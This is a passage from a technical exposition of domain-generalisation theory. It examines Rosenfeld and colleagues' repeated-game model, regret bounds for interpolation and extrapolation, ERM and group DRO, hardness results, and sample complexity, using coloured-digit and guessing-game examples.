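Two problems of the same form can still have different answers. The value of the game is the lowest worst-case risk the learner can guarantee. If the learner chooses between the colour rule and the shape rule, and the training flip rates are 10% and 20%, the value is the smaller of 20% + 10%·$\alpha$ and 25%. It rises from 20% at $\alpha=0$ to 25% at $\alpha=0.5$, then stays there. Even at $\alpha=100$, when the set of flip rates runs from −990% to 1,020%, the value is 25%.

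In this example, the value shows a five-point gap between interpolation and extrapolation, but the size of the gap depends on how good the learner's fallback is, not on how far the domains extend. If the shape rule were wrong 45% of the time, the value would climb until $\alpha=2.5$ and stop at 45%. It could never pass 50%, because a coin toss has a 50% error on everything in the set.

An extra training domain cannot lower the value either. The game assumes that the learner already knows every training risk exactly, so a new domain only gives the adversary more options. For example, the 26% domain that made group DRO switch to the shape rule raises the value from 20% to 25%. This conflicts with the expectation that a learner benefits from seeing more domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues want a rate at which experience of more domains reduces the learner's losses, and this game has no such rate.

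Playing the game many times and adding up the losses shows nothing more about difficulty. Let $V$ be the value. The learner can keep its loss to at most $V$ in every round by repeating its best predictor. The adversary can force a loss of at least $V$ in every round, because every predictor has a risk of at least $V$ on some allowed domain. With best play, the total loss over $T$ rounds is therefore exactly $TV$. At $\alpha=0$, the learner picks colour and the adversary replies with the 20% domain in every round.

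Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline, the total loss of the best single predictor in hindsight. It matters that this baseline spans all the rounds. Agarwal and Zhang's one-round criterion also has a baseline, the lowest attainable risk in each domain, but if that game were repeated, the two sides would still face the same problem in every round. The baseline would change only the number $V$.

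The last objection from Rosenfeld and colleagues is that an opponent seldom chooses the test domains. Suppose a learner with $\alpha=1$ uses the shape rule and then meets 50 domains in a row with a flip rate of 15%. It would be odd to keep preparing for a flip rate of 30%. They would treat the run as evidence about what comes next and switch to colour, which avoids ten errors per hundred images as long as the pattern lasts.

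This objection is weaker than the others. A worst-case guarantee is useful when nobody knows how the test domains arise, whether or not an opponent exists. Rosenfeld and colleagues accept such guarantees for safety-critical uses, and their bounds for the repeated game also hold for the worst possible sequence of domains. They offer the repeated game as a supplement to one-round models.

### Finding the best predictor

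The number of corners determines how many risks the learner must compare, but it does not measure how hard it is to find the predictor that minimises the largest risk. When the losses are convex, the group DRO objective is also convex, so the learner cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Negative weights can make the objective non-convex, and the learner may then get stuck in such a minimum.

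The hardness result that Rosenfeld and colleagues prove for the repeated game does not depend on repetition, because the adversary in their proof plays the same combination of domains in every round. Adding label noise to their construction turns it into a hard one-round problem. (This version is not in their paper.)

A small example uses a linear predictor with five inputs and squared-error loss. The coefficients $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_5$ must be non-negative and sum to one. All variables have mean zero, and the labels are unrelated to the inputs.

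| | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean square of each input | 2.5 | 4 |
| Mean product of $X_1$ or $X_2$ with $X_3$, $X_4$ or $X_5$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Other mean products of two inputs | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of the label | 2 | 0 |

The first domain has the higher risk for every permitted predictor. With $\alpha=1$ the worst corner is therefore always twice the first domain minus the second, and the learner must minimise

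$$2R_1-R_2=4+\sum_i\beta_i^2+2(\beta_1+\beta_2)(\beta_3+\beta_4+\beta_5).$$

Dividing the weight equally between $X_1$ and $X_2$ gives an objective of 4.5. Dividing it equally among $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$ gives 4.33, which is the minimum. But moving a little weight from the first pair to the other three raises the objective, so a learner that only takes small steps that lower it can stay at 4.5.

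With many inputs, we can draw each as a dot and join two dots if their mean product is positive. The best coefficients then give the size of the largest set of dots with no two joined. Finding this size is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of dots, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

In a one-round game, extrapolation can thus be computationally harder than interpolation, but the gap here comes from domains that cannot exist. In the combination above, the mean square of $X_1+X_2-X_3-X_4-X_5$ is −7, so no real domain matches it. If a corner is a real distribution, its risk is an average of convex losses and is therefore convex, as is the largest risk over several such corners. With a convex loss, negative weights can make the largest risk non-convex only if the set contains signed measures, which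 for the coloured digits requires $\alpha>1$. It seems wrong to read this kind of hardness as a fact about real unseen domains, since it disappears once the set excludes the impossible ones.

### Examples from each domain

With finite data, the learner has to estimate the training risks, and negative weights magnify its mistakes. To estimate the colour rule's error in the 20% domain with a standard error of one percentage point, it needs 1,600 images. At $\alpha=7$, the corner that matches the 90% test domain has a risk of $8R_1-7R_2$. The variance per image is then

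$$8^2\times0.16+7^2\times0.09=14.65,$$

compared with 0.16 for the 20% domain alone. The same precision takes about 146,500 images from each domain, and MNIST has only 70,000 in total. Ranking colour against shape needs far fewer, because errors of 90% and 25% are easy to tell apart. Still, this is a statistical cost of extrapolation within a single round. Rosenfeld and colleagues do not see it because they count domains and assume unlimited data from each.

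The question in multi-distribution learning is how many examples a learner needs to bring its largest risk over $k$ given distributions within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. For a class of rules with VC dimension $d$, learning a single distribution takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Learning each distribution separately takes $k$ times as many.

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, let the learner decide where to draw its next example in light of those it has already seen. For a finite list of $N$ rules and a failure probability of $\delta$, their method needs on the order of

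$$\frac{\log N+k\log(k/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, so the cost of extra distributions is added to the cost of learning instead of multiplying it. For infinite classes their bound had a further term, $dk/\varepsilon$. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, removed it and matched the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Here are the figures for $d=1000$, $k=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, without constants and logarithms:

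| | Order | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 400,000 |
| Each distribution learned separately | $dk/\varepsilon^2$ | 8,000,000 |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2+dk/\varepsilon$ | 808,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ | 408,000 |

Adding nineteen distributions to the first increases the number of examples needed by only 2%. Finding a good rule takes roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which the distributions can share, while checking a given rule on one distribution takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$, no matter how rich the class is.

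The saving requires that the learner be allowed to return a probability distribution over rules. Zhang and colleagues prove that if it must return a single rule from the class, some problems require on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples. The learner must also be able to go back for more data. In *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) study learners that collect data in $r$ batches. If some rule makes no mistakes on any distribution, the number of examples needed is roughly $dk^{\Theta(1/r)}/\varepsilon$, where $\Theta(1/r)$ stands for a constant multiple of $1/r$. The saving is therefore lost with a single batch, but a number of batches proportional to $\log k$ reduces the factor $k^{\Theta(1/r)}$ to a constant. If no rule is perfect, about $\sqrt k$ batches are enough to achieve the near-optimal sample size of $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$.

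The learner receives all these batches before it commits to a predictor, so the game still has one round. The bounds measure how hard interpolation is, since a learner that guards against each of the $k$ distributions also guards against every mixture of them.

### The number of domains

One-round models can also give a rate at which more domains help, provided that the domains are random draws from a common source. The bound based on the domain shattering dimension is one such result. Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, give another. Their learner gets $m$ examples from each of $n$ random domains and aims for a low average risk on new ones. Under covariate shift, for typical classes of predictors, ERM's average risk exceeds the lowest in the class by at most the order of

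$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 10,000 images from each of four domains, the two terms are 0.005 and 0.5, again ignoring constants. More images per domain would reduce only the first term.

They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate for covariate shift in general. In their game, one player designs a learning algorithm and an opponent then chooses the source of the domains. If the source has only one domain, the learner has $mn$ ordinary examples. If each domain consists of one input with one label, the $m$ examples from a domain are identical, so the learner in effect has $n$ examples, however large $m$ is. Combining the two cases gives a lower bound of the same order as ERM's upper bound.

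The number of domains matters less under stronger assumptions. If any two domains differ by at most $\sigma$, measured by a distance that bounds how much any predictor's risk can change between them, then $\sigma$ can replace the $1/\sqrt n$ term. This helps when there are few domains but doesn't improve the rate for large $n$. If instead no input is more than $\rho$ times as likely in one domain as in another, ERM's excess risk is at most a term of order $\rho/\sqrt{mn}$ plus $\rho-1$ times its training error. The second term vanishes when ERM fits its training data perfectly, so it can then do well on new domains after seeing enough data from just one.

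Gouk and colleagues conclude that general-purpose methods cannot substantially outperform ERM in these settings. This conclusion concerns rates on the hardest problems in each setting, and it does not make ERM the right choice for the coloured digits, which are not a case of covariate shift. An earlier version of the paper, *Finding lost DG* by Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), is not restricted to covariate shift and obtains the same rate for ERM. But it too measures average risk over domains from the same source as the training domains, so it treats a test domain with a flip rate of 90%, after training on 10% and 20%, as an unlucky draw from that source.

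Li, Gouk and Hospedales also suggest that a strategy that works well on average should work well in the worst case, because their upper bound on the risk in most unseen domains rises with the bound on average risk. The coloured digits can provide a counterexample. If 5% of domains have a flip rate of 90% and the rest have a rate of 15%, colour has the lower average error but a much higher worst-case error, and a bound that depends only on the average cannot reflect this.

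In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang prove a lower bound on excess error for a model in which labels change between domains. Each domain sets each input's label by tossing a biased coin, and the learner must predict which label is more common across domains. Unlimited data from one domain reveal only one toss per input. Suppose there are $s$ inputs, the rules can label them in every possible way, and the coins may be almost fair. Then the excess error after $E$ domains can shrink no faster than $\sqrt{(s-1)/E}$, and halving this bound takes four times as many domains.

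Wang and colleagues also trained networks on coloured digits with random flip rates between 0% and 100%, and tested them at 50%, where colour is useless. ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0% with four training domains to 71.4% with six and 74.4% with 192, close to the shape rule's 75%. Group DRO's figures were almost the same. Accuracy probably rose because the average of many such flip rates is close to 50%, so the pooled data no longer favour colour. The result agrees with the claim that more domains help, but it does not test the coin-toss bound.

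### Where distance does matter

The flat value in the coloured-digit game comes from its set of test domains and is not a general feature of one-round games. The model of Kostin and colleagues also has one round, but its adversary chooses both the shift and an explanation that fits the training data. In the hospital example, where the data do not determine the drug's effect, extrapolating further is harder, since even the best predictor's worst-case risk rises without limit as the allowed shift in dose grows. No predictor has the same risk under every explanation and every shift, so the learner has no equivalent of the shape rule.

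Rosenfeld and colleagues are therefore right about the game they criticise, but their argument does not apply to every one-round game. One-round models can show that extrapolation leads to a higher value, a harder optimisation problem or a need for more data, and they can include risks that the data do not identify. However, they omit a learner that revises its predictor after each test domain.

The bounds for random domains do not measure adaptation either. They compare a learner trained on ten domains with another trained on twenty, and they assume that every domain comes from the same source. That assumption fails if the flip rate drifts from 10% to 20%, 30% and 40% in successive years, and a one-round model discards the information in the order of the domains. Measuring how quickly a learner adapts, or how much loss it incurs while adapting, requires a game in which it meets the domains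 one after another.

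## Measuring difficulty with a repeated game

Rosenfeld and colleagues model domain generalisation as a game of $T$ rounds. The learner starts out knowing the risk function $R_e$ of each of the $E$ training domains. In round $t$:

1. The learner picks a predictor with parameters $\beta_t$ from an allowed set $B$.
2. The adversary sees this choice and picks weights $\lambda_{t,1},\dots,\lambda_{t,E}$ that sum to one. For interpolation the weights must be non-negative. For extrapolation they may fall to $-\alpha$.
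3. The learner suffers the loss $f_t(\beta_t)=\sum_e\lambda_{t,e}R_e(\beta_t)$ and finds out which weights the adversary used.

The learner's score is its cumulative regret:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\beta_t)-\min_{\beta\in B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\beta).$$

The second term is the total loss of the best single predictor, chosen after all $T$ domains are known. Regret is sublinear if its average per round tends to zero as $T$ grows. The value of the game, $V_T$, is the regret when both sides play optimally.

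In a guessing game, for example, the outcome is always 1 in one training domain and always −1 in the other. The learner guesses a number $\beta$, and its loss is half the squared error, so the risks in the two domains are $\tfrac12(\beta-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\beta+1)^2$. A mixture of the domains with mean outcome $m$ has risk $\tfrac12(\beta-m)^2+\tfrac12(1-m^2)$, where the second term is noise that no guess can remove.

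Suppose the adversary tosses a fair coin in each round to choose between the two domains. Every guess then loses at least ½ on average, so any learner's expected total loss is at least $T/2$. The best single guess in hindsight is the average outcome, and its expected total loss is $T/2-\tfrac12$. Subtracting this from the learner's loss removes the part caused by the coin and leaves only the part caused by not knowing the average in advance. Subtracting the loss of the best guess for each separate round would not help, because those guesses lose nothing and every learner would still be left with about $T/2$.

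A learner with sublinear regret eventually does as well per round as the best fixed predictor, without knowing the sequence of domains beforehand. If the domains are independent draws from one source, the best fixed predictor is the one with the lowest average risk. If the sequence is so varied that an invariant predictor does best in hindsight, the learner's average loss will approach that of the invariant predictor. For example, if the colour flip rate in a coloured digits task alternates between 10% and 90%, the colour rule averages 50% error and the shape rule 25%, so a learner with sublinear regret choosing between the two rules would have to approach 25% average error.

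The guarantee depends heavily on the third step of each round. The learner needs labelled data from a test domain to learn its risk function, and domain generalisation normally rules this out. The game therefore suits a hospital that finds out the true diagnoses some weeks after making its predictions, but not a system that never gets this feedback.

### Logarithmic regret inside the hull

For interpolation, Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that every training risk is strongly convex and smooth. This means that its curvature (its second derivative along any direction) lies between two positive numbers, $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$. They also define

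$$g=\min_{\beta\in B}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\Bigl\|\sum_e\lambda_e\nabla R_e(\beta)\Bigr\|,$$

where $\lambda$ ranges over all mixtures. Whichever predictor the learner picks, the adversary can find a mixture on which the risk has a slope of at least $g$ at that point. If one predictor is optimal in every training domain, all the slopes there are zero and $g=0$. The further apart the domains' best predictors are, the larger $g$ tends to be.

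Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the value of the game after $t$ rounds:

$$V_t>\frac{g^2\sigma_{\min}}{16\,\sigma_{\max}^2}\log t.$$

The proof shows that round $t$ must add at least a constant divided by $t$. Let $\beta^*$ be the predictor with the lowest total loss over the previous rounds. The adversary's reply depends on how close the learner's new choice is to $\beta^*$.

- If the choice is far from $\beta^*$, the adversary plays the average of all the domains so far, which is itself a mixture of the training domains. The best predictor in hindsight is still $\beta^*$, and strong convexity means that the learner pays for its distance from it.
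- If the choice is close to $\beta^*$, the adversary plays a mixture with a slope of at least $g$ at the learner's choice. In hindsight, a predictor a little way down that slope would have been better. A step of length proportional to $1/t$ gains an amount of order $1/t$ on the new domain. It costs less than that on the old ones, because their total loss is flat at $\beta^*$.

Adding up $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1t$ gives slightly more than $\log t$.

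In the guessing game both curvatures are 1. The steeper of the two slopes at $\beta$ is $1+|\beta|$, which is smallest at $\beta=0$, so $g=1$. After 100 rounds the theorem guarantees a regret of at least $(\log 100)/16$, or about 0.29.

ERM achieves the same rate. In this game it plays the predictor with the lowest total loss over all past rounds, a strategy known in online learning as Follow-The-Leader. If the loss in round $s$ has slope $G_s$ at the learner's choice, ERM's regret is at most

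$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_{\min}}\Bigl(G_1^2+\frac{G_2^2}{2}+\dots+\frac{G_t^2}{t}\Bigr).$$

If the slopes are bounded, this also grows like $\log t$, which is the best possible rate against an adversary that may play any strongly convex function. So knowing the training domains, and that the adversary can only mix them, does not improve the learner's rate.

The guessing game shows where the $1/t$ comes from. (The calculations for this example, apart from the theorem's bound, are not in the paper.) ERM guesses the average of the past mean outcomes. If round $t$ has mean $m_t$, it adds exactly

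$$\frac{(m_t-\beta_t)^2}{2t}$$

to ERM's regret, because a new domain can only move an average of $t$ domains by a fraction $1/t$ of the distance. If the learner starts at zero and the outcomes alternate between 1 and −1, ERM's regret after 100 rounds is 3.55. It cannot exceed 8.9 for any sequence.

The theorem's constant is conservative here. Suppose that the adversary draws a number $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1, keeps it secret and plays the "1" domain with probability $p$ in every round. Even a learner that makes the best possible use of past outcomes then has an expected regret of

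$$\tfrac13\Bigl(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{T+1}\Bigr),$$

which is 1.73 after 100 rounds, six times the theorem's figure. The rate is still logarithmic.

Rosenfeld and colleagues use this to derive a bound for a single further round. After $t$ domains, one more adds regret of at least order $1/t$, and ERM achieves this rate. They describe it as the first tight bound of this kind for one-round domain generalisation. However, the risk on the next domain need not fall like $1/t$. In the alternating sequence, ERM's guess before round 100 is about 0.01 and the outcome is −1. Its loss is 0.51, almost the same as in the first round. Its regret rises by only 0.005 because the best fixed guess also does badly in that round, and regret excludes the loss they share.

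The $t$ in the bound also counts rounds of the game, not training domains. The number of training domains does not appear in Theorem 1, though it may affect $g$ and the curvatures.

### Why the loss needs curvature

ERM's logarithmic rate can fail inside the hull if the loss has no curvature. Take the coloured digits with training flip rates of 10% and 40%, and let the learner choose between the colour rule and the shape rule by their error rates. Suppose that the test domains alternate between 40% and 10%, and that ERM picks colour when the two totals are equal:

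| | Colour rule's error (%) | Shape rule's error (%) | ERM's choice | ERM's error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd rounds, flip rate 40% | 40 | 25 | Colour | 40 |
| Even rounds, flip rate 10% | 10 | 25 | Shape | 25 |

After every two rounds the totals are equal again and the pattern repeats. ERM has an average error of 32.5%, while either rule on its own averages 25%. ERM's total regret therefore grows linearly, by 7.5 percentage points per round. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) also states that ERM on the data observed so far does not have low regret in general.

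The exponential weights algorithm avoids this problem. It keeps a weight for each rule and multiplies it by $e^{-\eta\times\text{loss}}$ after every round. (Group DRO uses a similar update but gives more weight to domains with high loss.) The algorithm can then pick a rule at random according to the weights, which works for any bounded loss and keeps regret at most of order $\sqrt T$. Alternatively, it can average the rules' predictions, which gives faster rates for squared error.

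No learner can improve on that rate for the two colour-and-shape domains. If a fair coin picks the flip rate in each round, both rules have an expected error of 25%, but one will end up with a lower total error by chance. The expected regret is about $0.06\sqrt T$, or 6.0 after 10,000 rounds. Allowing negative weights does not change the order of this rate. When the learner mixes the two rules at random, its error in each domain is linear in the mixing probability, and so is any affine combination of these errors.

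So the difference between logarithmic regret for interpolation and $\sqrt T$ regret for extrapolation depends on strong convexity. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that an extension to all convex losses might eliminate this statistical gap, and it does in the two-rule example.

### Three theorems on extrapolation

Theorem 2 concerns an adversary that may use negative weights and sees the learner's choice before replying. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against it. The proof uses two risks with a single parameter, which for $\alpha=1$ are

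$$R_1(\beta)=\beta^2,\qquad R_2(\beta)=\beta^4+\tfrac12\beta^2.$$

Let $\beta$ lie between −2 and 2. If the learner picks a $\beta$ of size less than 1, the adversary plays

$$2R_1-R_2=\tfrac32\beta^2-\beta^4,$$

and otherwise it plays $R_1$. The learner's loss is never negative with the first reply and is at least 1 with the second. Suppose that the adversary gave the second reply in at least half of the rounds. The learner has then lost at least $T/2$, while $\beta=0$ would have lost nothing. If it gave the first reply in more than half of the rounds, $\beta=2$ would have been far better. Its loss is $6-16=-10$ for each first reply and 4 for each second reply, so its total is below $-3T$. Either way, the learner's regret is at least $T/2$.

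Theorem 3 weakens the adversary by making it fix the whole sequence before the game starts. Even so, achieving sublinear regret is NP-hard. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this with a reduction from the problem of finding the largest stable set in a graph, which is the largest set of dots with no two joined by a line. Let the graph have $n$ dots, and let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 for each joined pair and 0 elsewhere. The learner spreads a total weight of one over the dots, and the training risks are

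$$R_1(\beta)=\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,\beta^\top(nI+A)\beta,\qquad R_2(\beta)=\frac{n-1}{\alpha}\,\|\beta\|^2.$$

Both are strongly convex. In every round the adversary plays

$$(1+\alpha)R_1-\alpha R_2=\beta^\top(I+A)\beta.$$

The lowest value of this function is $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the size of the largest stable set (Motzkin and Straus, 1965). A learner whose regret per round falls below $1/n$ has an average loss between $1/\gamma$ and $2/\gamma$, which determines $\gamma$ to within a factor of two. No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate $\gamma$ this closely for every graph unless P = NP. The argument requires the regret to fall below $1/n$ within a number of rounds polynomial in $n$.

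The five-input graph in the one-round example joins each of two dots to each of the other three. Its largest stable set has three dots, and the lowest loss is ⅓. A learner stuck at a local minimum where the loss is ½ has a regret of $T/6$ after $T$ rounds.

Theorem 4 leaves out computing time and gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt T$ on regret, even if the adversary must fix its sequence in advance. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite Suggala and Netrapalli (2020) for Follow-The-Perturbed-Leader, a method that matches this rate. It adds a random linear function of the parameters to the sum of past losses and plays the minimiser, which makes it a noisy version of ERM. However, it requires an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that can approximately minimise non-convex functions.

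| Allowed weights | Adversary | Regret | Size at $T=10{,}000$, ignoring constants | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative | Sees each choice | Order $\log T$ | 9.2 | ERM |
| At least $-\alpha$ | Fixes its sequence first | Order $\sqrt T$ | 100 | Noisy ERM with an oracle |
| At least $-\alpha$ | Sees each choice | Order $T$ | 10,000 | No method does better |

Rosenfeld and colleagues consider the gap between $\log T$ and $\sqrt T$ fairly small. If we again ignore constants, a learner needs about 650 rounds to reduce its average regret to 0.01 when total regret grows as $\log T$, and 10,000 when it grows as $\sqrt T$. Average regret still tends to zero in both cases, so the learner eventually does about as well on average as the best fixed predictor.

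They describe the computational difference as exponential. NP-hardness supports a weaker claim, that no algorithm runs in polynomial time unless P = NP.

### Theorem 4 with fixed domains

There is a gap in the proof of Theorem 4. It uses a reduction from prediction with expert advice, in which several experts make new forecasts in each round and the learner decides how much weight to give each of them. If $\tilde\theta_t$ holds the forecasts for round $t$, $\theta^*$ is the outcome and $\delta$ holds the learner's weights, the first domain's risk is

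$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\Bigl[\ell(\delta^\top\tilde\theta_t,\theta^*)+\|\delta\|^2\Bigr].$$

This risk depends on $\tilde\theta_t$, so the domain changes from round to round. In the game, the training domains stay fixed and only the weights may change. The proof therefore applies to a stronger adversary than the one in the game.

The rate of $\sqrt T$ is nevertheless correct for fixed domains, as the following example shows. It is not in the paper. Consider a linear predictor $\beta X$ with squared error and $\beta$ between −1 and 1. Apart from constants, which cancel in the regret, let the two risks be

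$$R_1=\beta^2-\tfrac12\beta,\qquad R_2=5\beta^2-\tfrac32\beta.$$

Real domains can have these risks. The mean square of $X$ is 1 in the first and 5 in the second, and the mean product of $X$ and $Y$ is ¼ in the first and ¾ in the second. With $\alpha=1$, let the adversary toss a fair coin for every round before the game and play either $R_1$ or

$$2R_1-R_2=-3\beta^2+\tfrac12\beta.$$

The average of the two losses is $-\beta^2$, so no learner can expect to lose less than −1 per round. In hindsight, either $\beta=1$ or $\beta=-1$ has benefited from the imbalance between heads and tails, so the expected regret is at least about $0.4\sqrt T$, which is 40 after 10,000 rounds. Since this is an average over coin tosses, for any given learner there is a sequence, fixed in advance, that leads to at least this much regret.

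Plain ERM does much worse on these two losses. Suppose the adversary alternates between $2R_1-R_2$ and $R_1$, and ERM plays $\beta=1$ to break ties. In every pair of rounds, ERM plays 1 and incurs a loss of −2.5, then switches to −1 and incurs a loss of 1.5, for a total of −1. Playing either endpoint in both rounds would have given a total of −2. The regret is therefore $T/2$, or 5,000 after 10,000 rounds. Enough noise makes the learner's choice close to a coin toss, so the adversary cannot make it wrong every time.

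The result that ERM is optimal for extrapolation therefore applies only to the noisy version, as Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge in the published abstract. They also see Theorem 4 as theoretical support for the finding of Sagawa and colleagues that group DRO needs strong regularisation. The connection is loose, because regularisation helped on Waterbirds by preventing the network from memorising its training images, whereas the noise in this game makes the learner's next choice hard to predict.

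### How impossible domains create the hardness

In Theorem 2, the predictor $\beta=2$ has a loss of −10 on the extrapolated domain. A squared error cannot be negative, so no real domain has this loss, and the combination is a signed measure.

Rosenfeld and colleagues give a regression problem that produces the two risks. The inputs are pairs $(z_1,z_2)$, the prediction is $\beta^2z_1+\beta z_2$, and the label is always zero. For $\alpha=1$ the domains are:

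| | Input | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First domain | $(0,\,1)$ | 1 |
| Second domain | $(0,\,\sqrt{1.5})$ | 1/3 |
| Second domain | $(\sqrt{1.5},\,0)$ | 2/3 |

Since every label is zero, $\beta=0$ predicts perfectly in both domains and in every mixture of them. The two domains have no inputs in common, so any negative weight gives some input a negative probability, and the mixtures are the only real distributions in the adversary's set. If the adversary had to choose a real domain, the learner could play $\beta=0$ in every round and have no regret. With signed measures, the same learner has a regret of $10T$, because $\beta=2$ has a loss of −10 on the impossible domain in every round.

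In Theorem 3 the adversary repeats one loss function, so the learner knows the domain after the first round. The theorem correctly shows that minimising a single known, non-convex function can be hard, but it does not involve adapting to new domains.

Here too, every hard case requires an impossible domain. Suppose the graph contains a chain of three dots, in which the middle one is joined to both ends but the ends are not joined to each other. Adding a weight $s$ to each end and taking $2s$ from the middle changes the quadratic part of the loss by $6s^2-8s^2=-2s^2$, so the loss curves downwards in that direction. A real domain cannot have such a loss, because squared error with a linear predictor is convex. If the graph has no such chain, it consists of separate groups within which every pair is joined. The largest stable set then takes one dot from each group, so it is quick to find.

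More generally, as in the one-round game, a convex loss gives every real domain a convex risk. Online gradient descent, a standard algorithm that moves the parameters a small step down the slope of the latest loss, has regret of order $\sqrt T$ for convex losses with bounded slopes on a bounded set of predictors. This bound holds even if the adversary sees each choice of parameters. An adversary restricted to real domains therefore could not force the linear regret of Theorem 2 or the hardness of Theorem 3, however far outside the hull those domains lay.

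The losses of neural networks are not convex in the parameters. Optimising them may be just as hard inside the hull as outside it, in which case these theorems would not show that extrapolation is the harder task.

### How far the weights can go before ERM's rate fails

A loss can have some negative weights and still be convex. The condition below is not in the paper, but it follows quickly from the paper's assumptions.

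Fix a predictor and a direction, and let $h_e$ be the curvature of $R_e$ there, with $\sigma_{\min}\le h_e\le\sigma_{\max}$. A combination of risks has the curvature $\sum_e\lambda_eh_e$. This is linear in the weights, so it is lowest at a corner of the adversary's set, where one domain has the weight $1+(E-1)\alpha$ and all the others have $-\alpha$. The worst case is that the favoured domain has the lowest curvature and the others have the highest:

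$$\sum_e\lambda_eh_e\;\ge\;\bigl(1+(E-1)\alpha\bigr)\sigma_{\min}-(E-1)\alpha\,\sigma_{\max}.$$

The right-hand side is positive when

$$\alpha<\frac{\sigma_{\min}}{(E-1)(\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min})}.$$

Below this threshold, every allowed combination is strongly convex. On a bounded set of predictors, ERM then has regret of order $\log T$ even if the adversary sees each choice. The lower bound of Theorem 1 still applies because the adversary can always choose a mixture, so the logarithmic rate is optimal. The constant in the upper bound grows as $\alpha$ approaches the threshold, because the bound divides by a curvature that tends to zero.

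In the two-domain example with risks $\beta^2-\tfrac12\beta$ and $5\beta^2-\tfrac32\beta$, the curvatures are 2 and 10, so the threshold is $2/8=0.25$. This is well below the $\alpha=1$ that produced a regret of order $\sqrt T$. With ten domains and the same range of curvatures, the threshold would be 0.028. Adding training domains lowers the threshold, partly because the same $\alpha$ then extends the hull further.

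The condition is sufficient but often far from necessary. In the coloured digits example, shape, colour and label can be coded as +1 or −1, with a linear predictor and squared error. At a flip rate of $q$, the curvatures then range from $2-|1-2q|$ to $2+|1-2q|$. Over the two training domains, with flip rates of 10% and 20%, they lie between 1.2 and 2.8, so the general formula gives a threshold of 0.75. But every combination stays strongly convex up to $\alpha=6$, where the set of flip rates runs from −50% to 80%. The formula gives a much lower threshold because it assumes the worst arrangement of high and low curvatures, and these two domains are far from it.

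The set only reaches the 90% test domain at $\alpha=7$, where it also includes a flip rate of −60%, at which the lowest curvature is −0.2. But for every genuine flip rate, from 0% to 100%, the lowest curvature is at least 1. An adversary restricted to genuine flip rates could therefore play the 90% domain in any round, and ERM's regret would still be logarithmic.

If the inputs have the same distribution in every domain, the squared error of a linear predictor has the same curvature in all of them, and the combinations remain convex for every $\alpha$. The guessing game meets this condition. With negative weights, the mean outcome can range from $-(1+2\alpha)$ to $1+2\alpha$ instead of from −1 to 1. If the learner's guesses may cover the same range, the game is the original scaled up by $1+2\alpha$, so its value is multiplied by $(1+2\alpha)^2$. At $\alpha=1$, extrapolation multiplies the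 regret by nine but leaves the rate unchanged.

The corners of that set are also signed measures. For example, twice the "1" domain minus the "−1" domain has the loss $\tfrac12(\beta-3)^2-4$, which is negative at $\beta=3$. But a real domain whose outcome is always 3 has the same loss without the −4, and subtracting a constant does not affect regret. Signed measures are therefore harmful in this game only when they change the shape of the loss.

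### Drifting domains

Rosenfeld and colleagues give gradual distribution shift as a setting where the repeated game's advantages over one-round models are clear. A learner can adapt to such a shift, but cumulative regret does not reward this adaptation well because the baseline is a single fixed predictor.

Suppose that the mean outcome in the guessing game rises in equal steps from −1 in round 1 to 1 in round 100. The adversary can do this using mixtures alone. Compare ERM with a learner that simply plays the best guess for the previous round's domain, where both guess zero in the first round:

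| | Total loss | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|
| Best single guess in hindsight ($\beta=0$) | 50.0 | 0 |
| ERM | 50.8 | 0.8 |
| Best guess for the previous domain | 33.5 | −16.5 |
| Best guess for each round's domain | 33.0 | −17.0 |

ERM's regret is very low, but its loss is about 50% higher than that of the simple alternative. Its guess lags behind because it gives a domain from 90 rounds ago as much weight as the latest one.

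However, copying the previous domain does badly when the outcomes alternate between 1 and −1. Its guess is wrong by 2 in every round after the first, and its regret grows by 1.5 per round. ERM limits regret on every sequence but does poorly on a predictable one. A user who expects steady drift needs a baseline that may change over time. They also need some limit on how fast the domains change, since no learner can predict coin flips.

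### ERM's optimality and its failures

Rosenfeld and colleagues find it suspicious that ERM, possibly with noise, is optimal in both versions of the game, because it often fails in practice. They take this as strong evidence that reweighting the training distributions may be the wrong model for extrapolation to new domains, though it may suit shifts between known subpopulations. They suggest restricting the adversary differently and looking for representations in which the domains' losses have a more favourable geometry.

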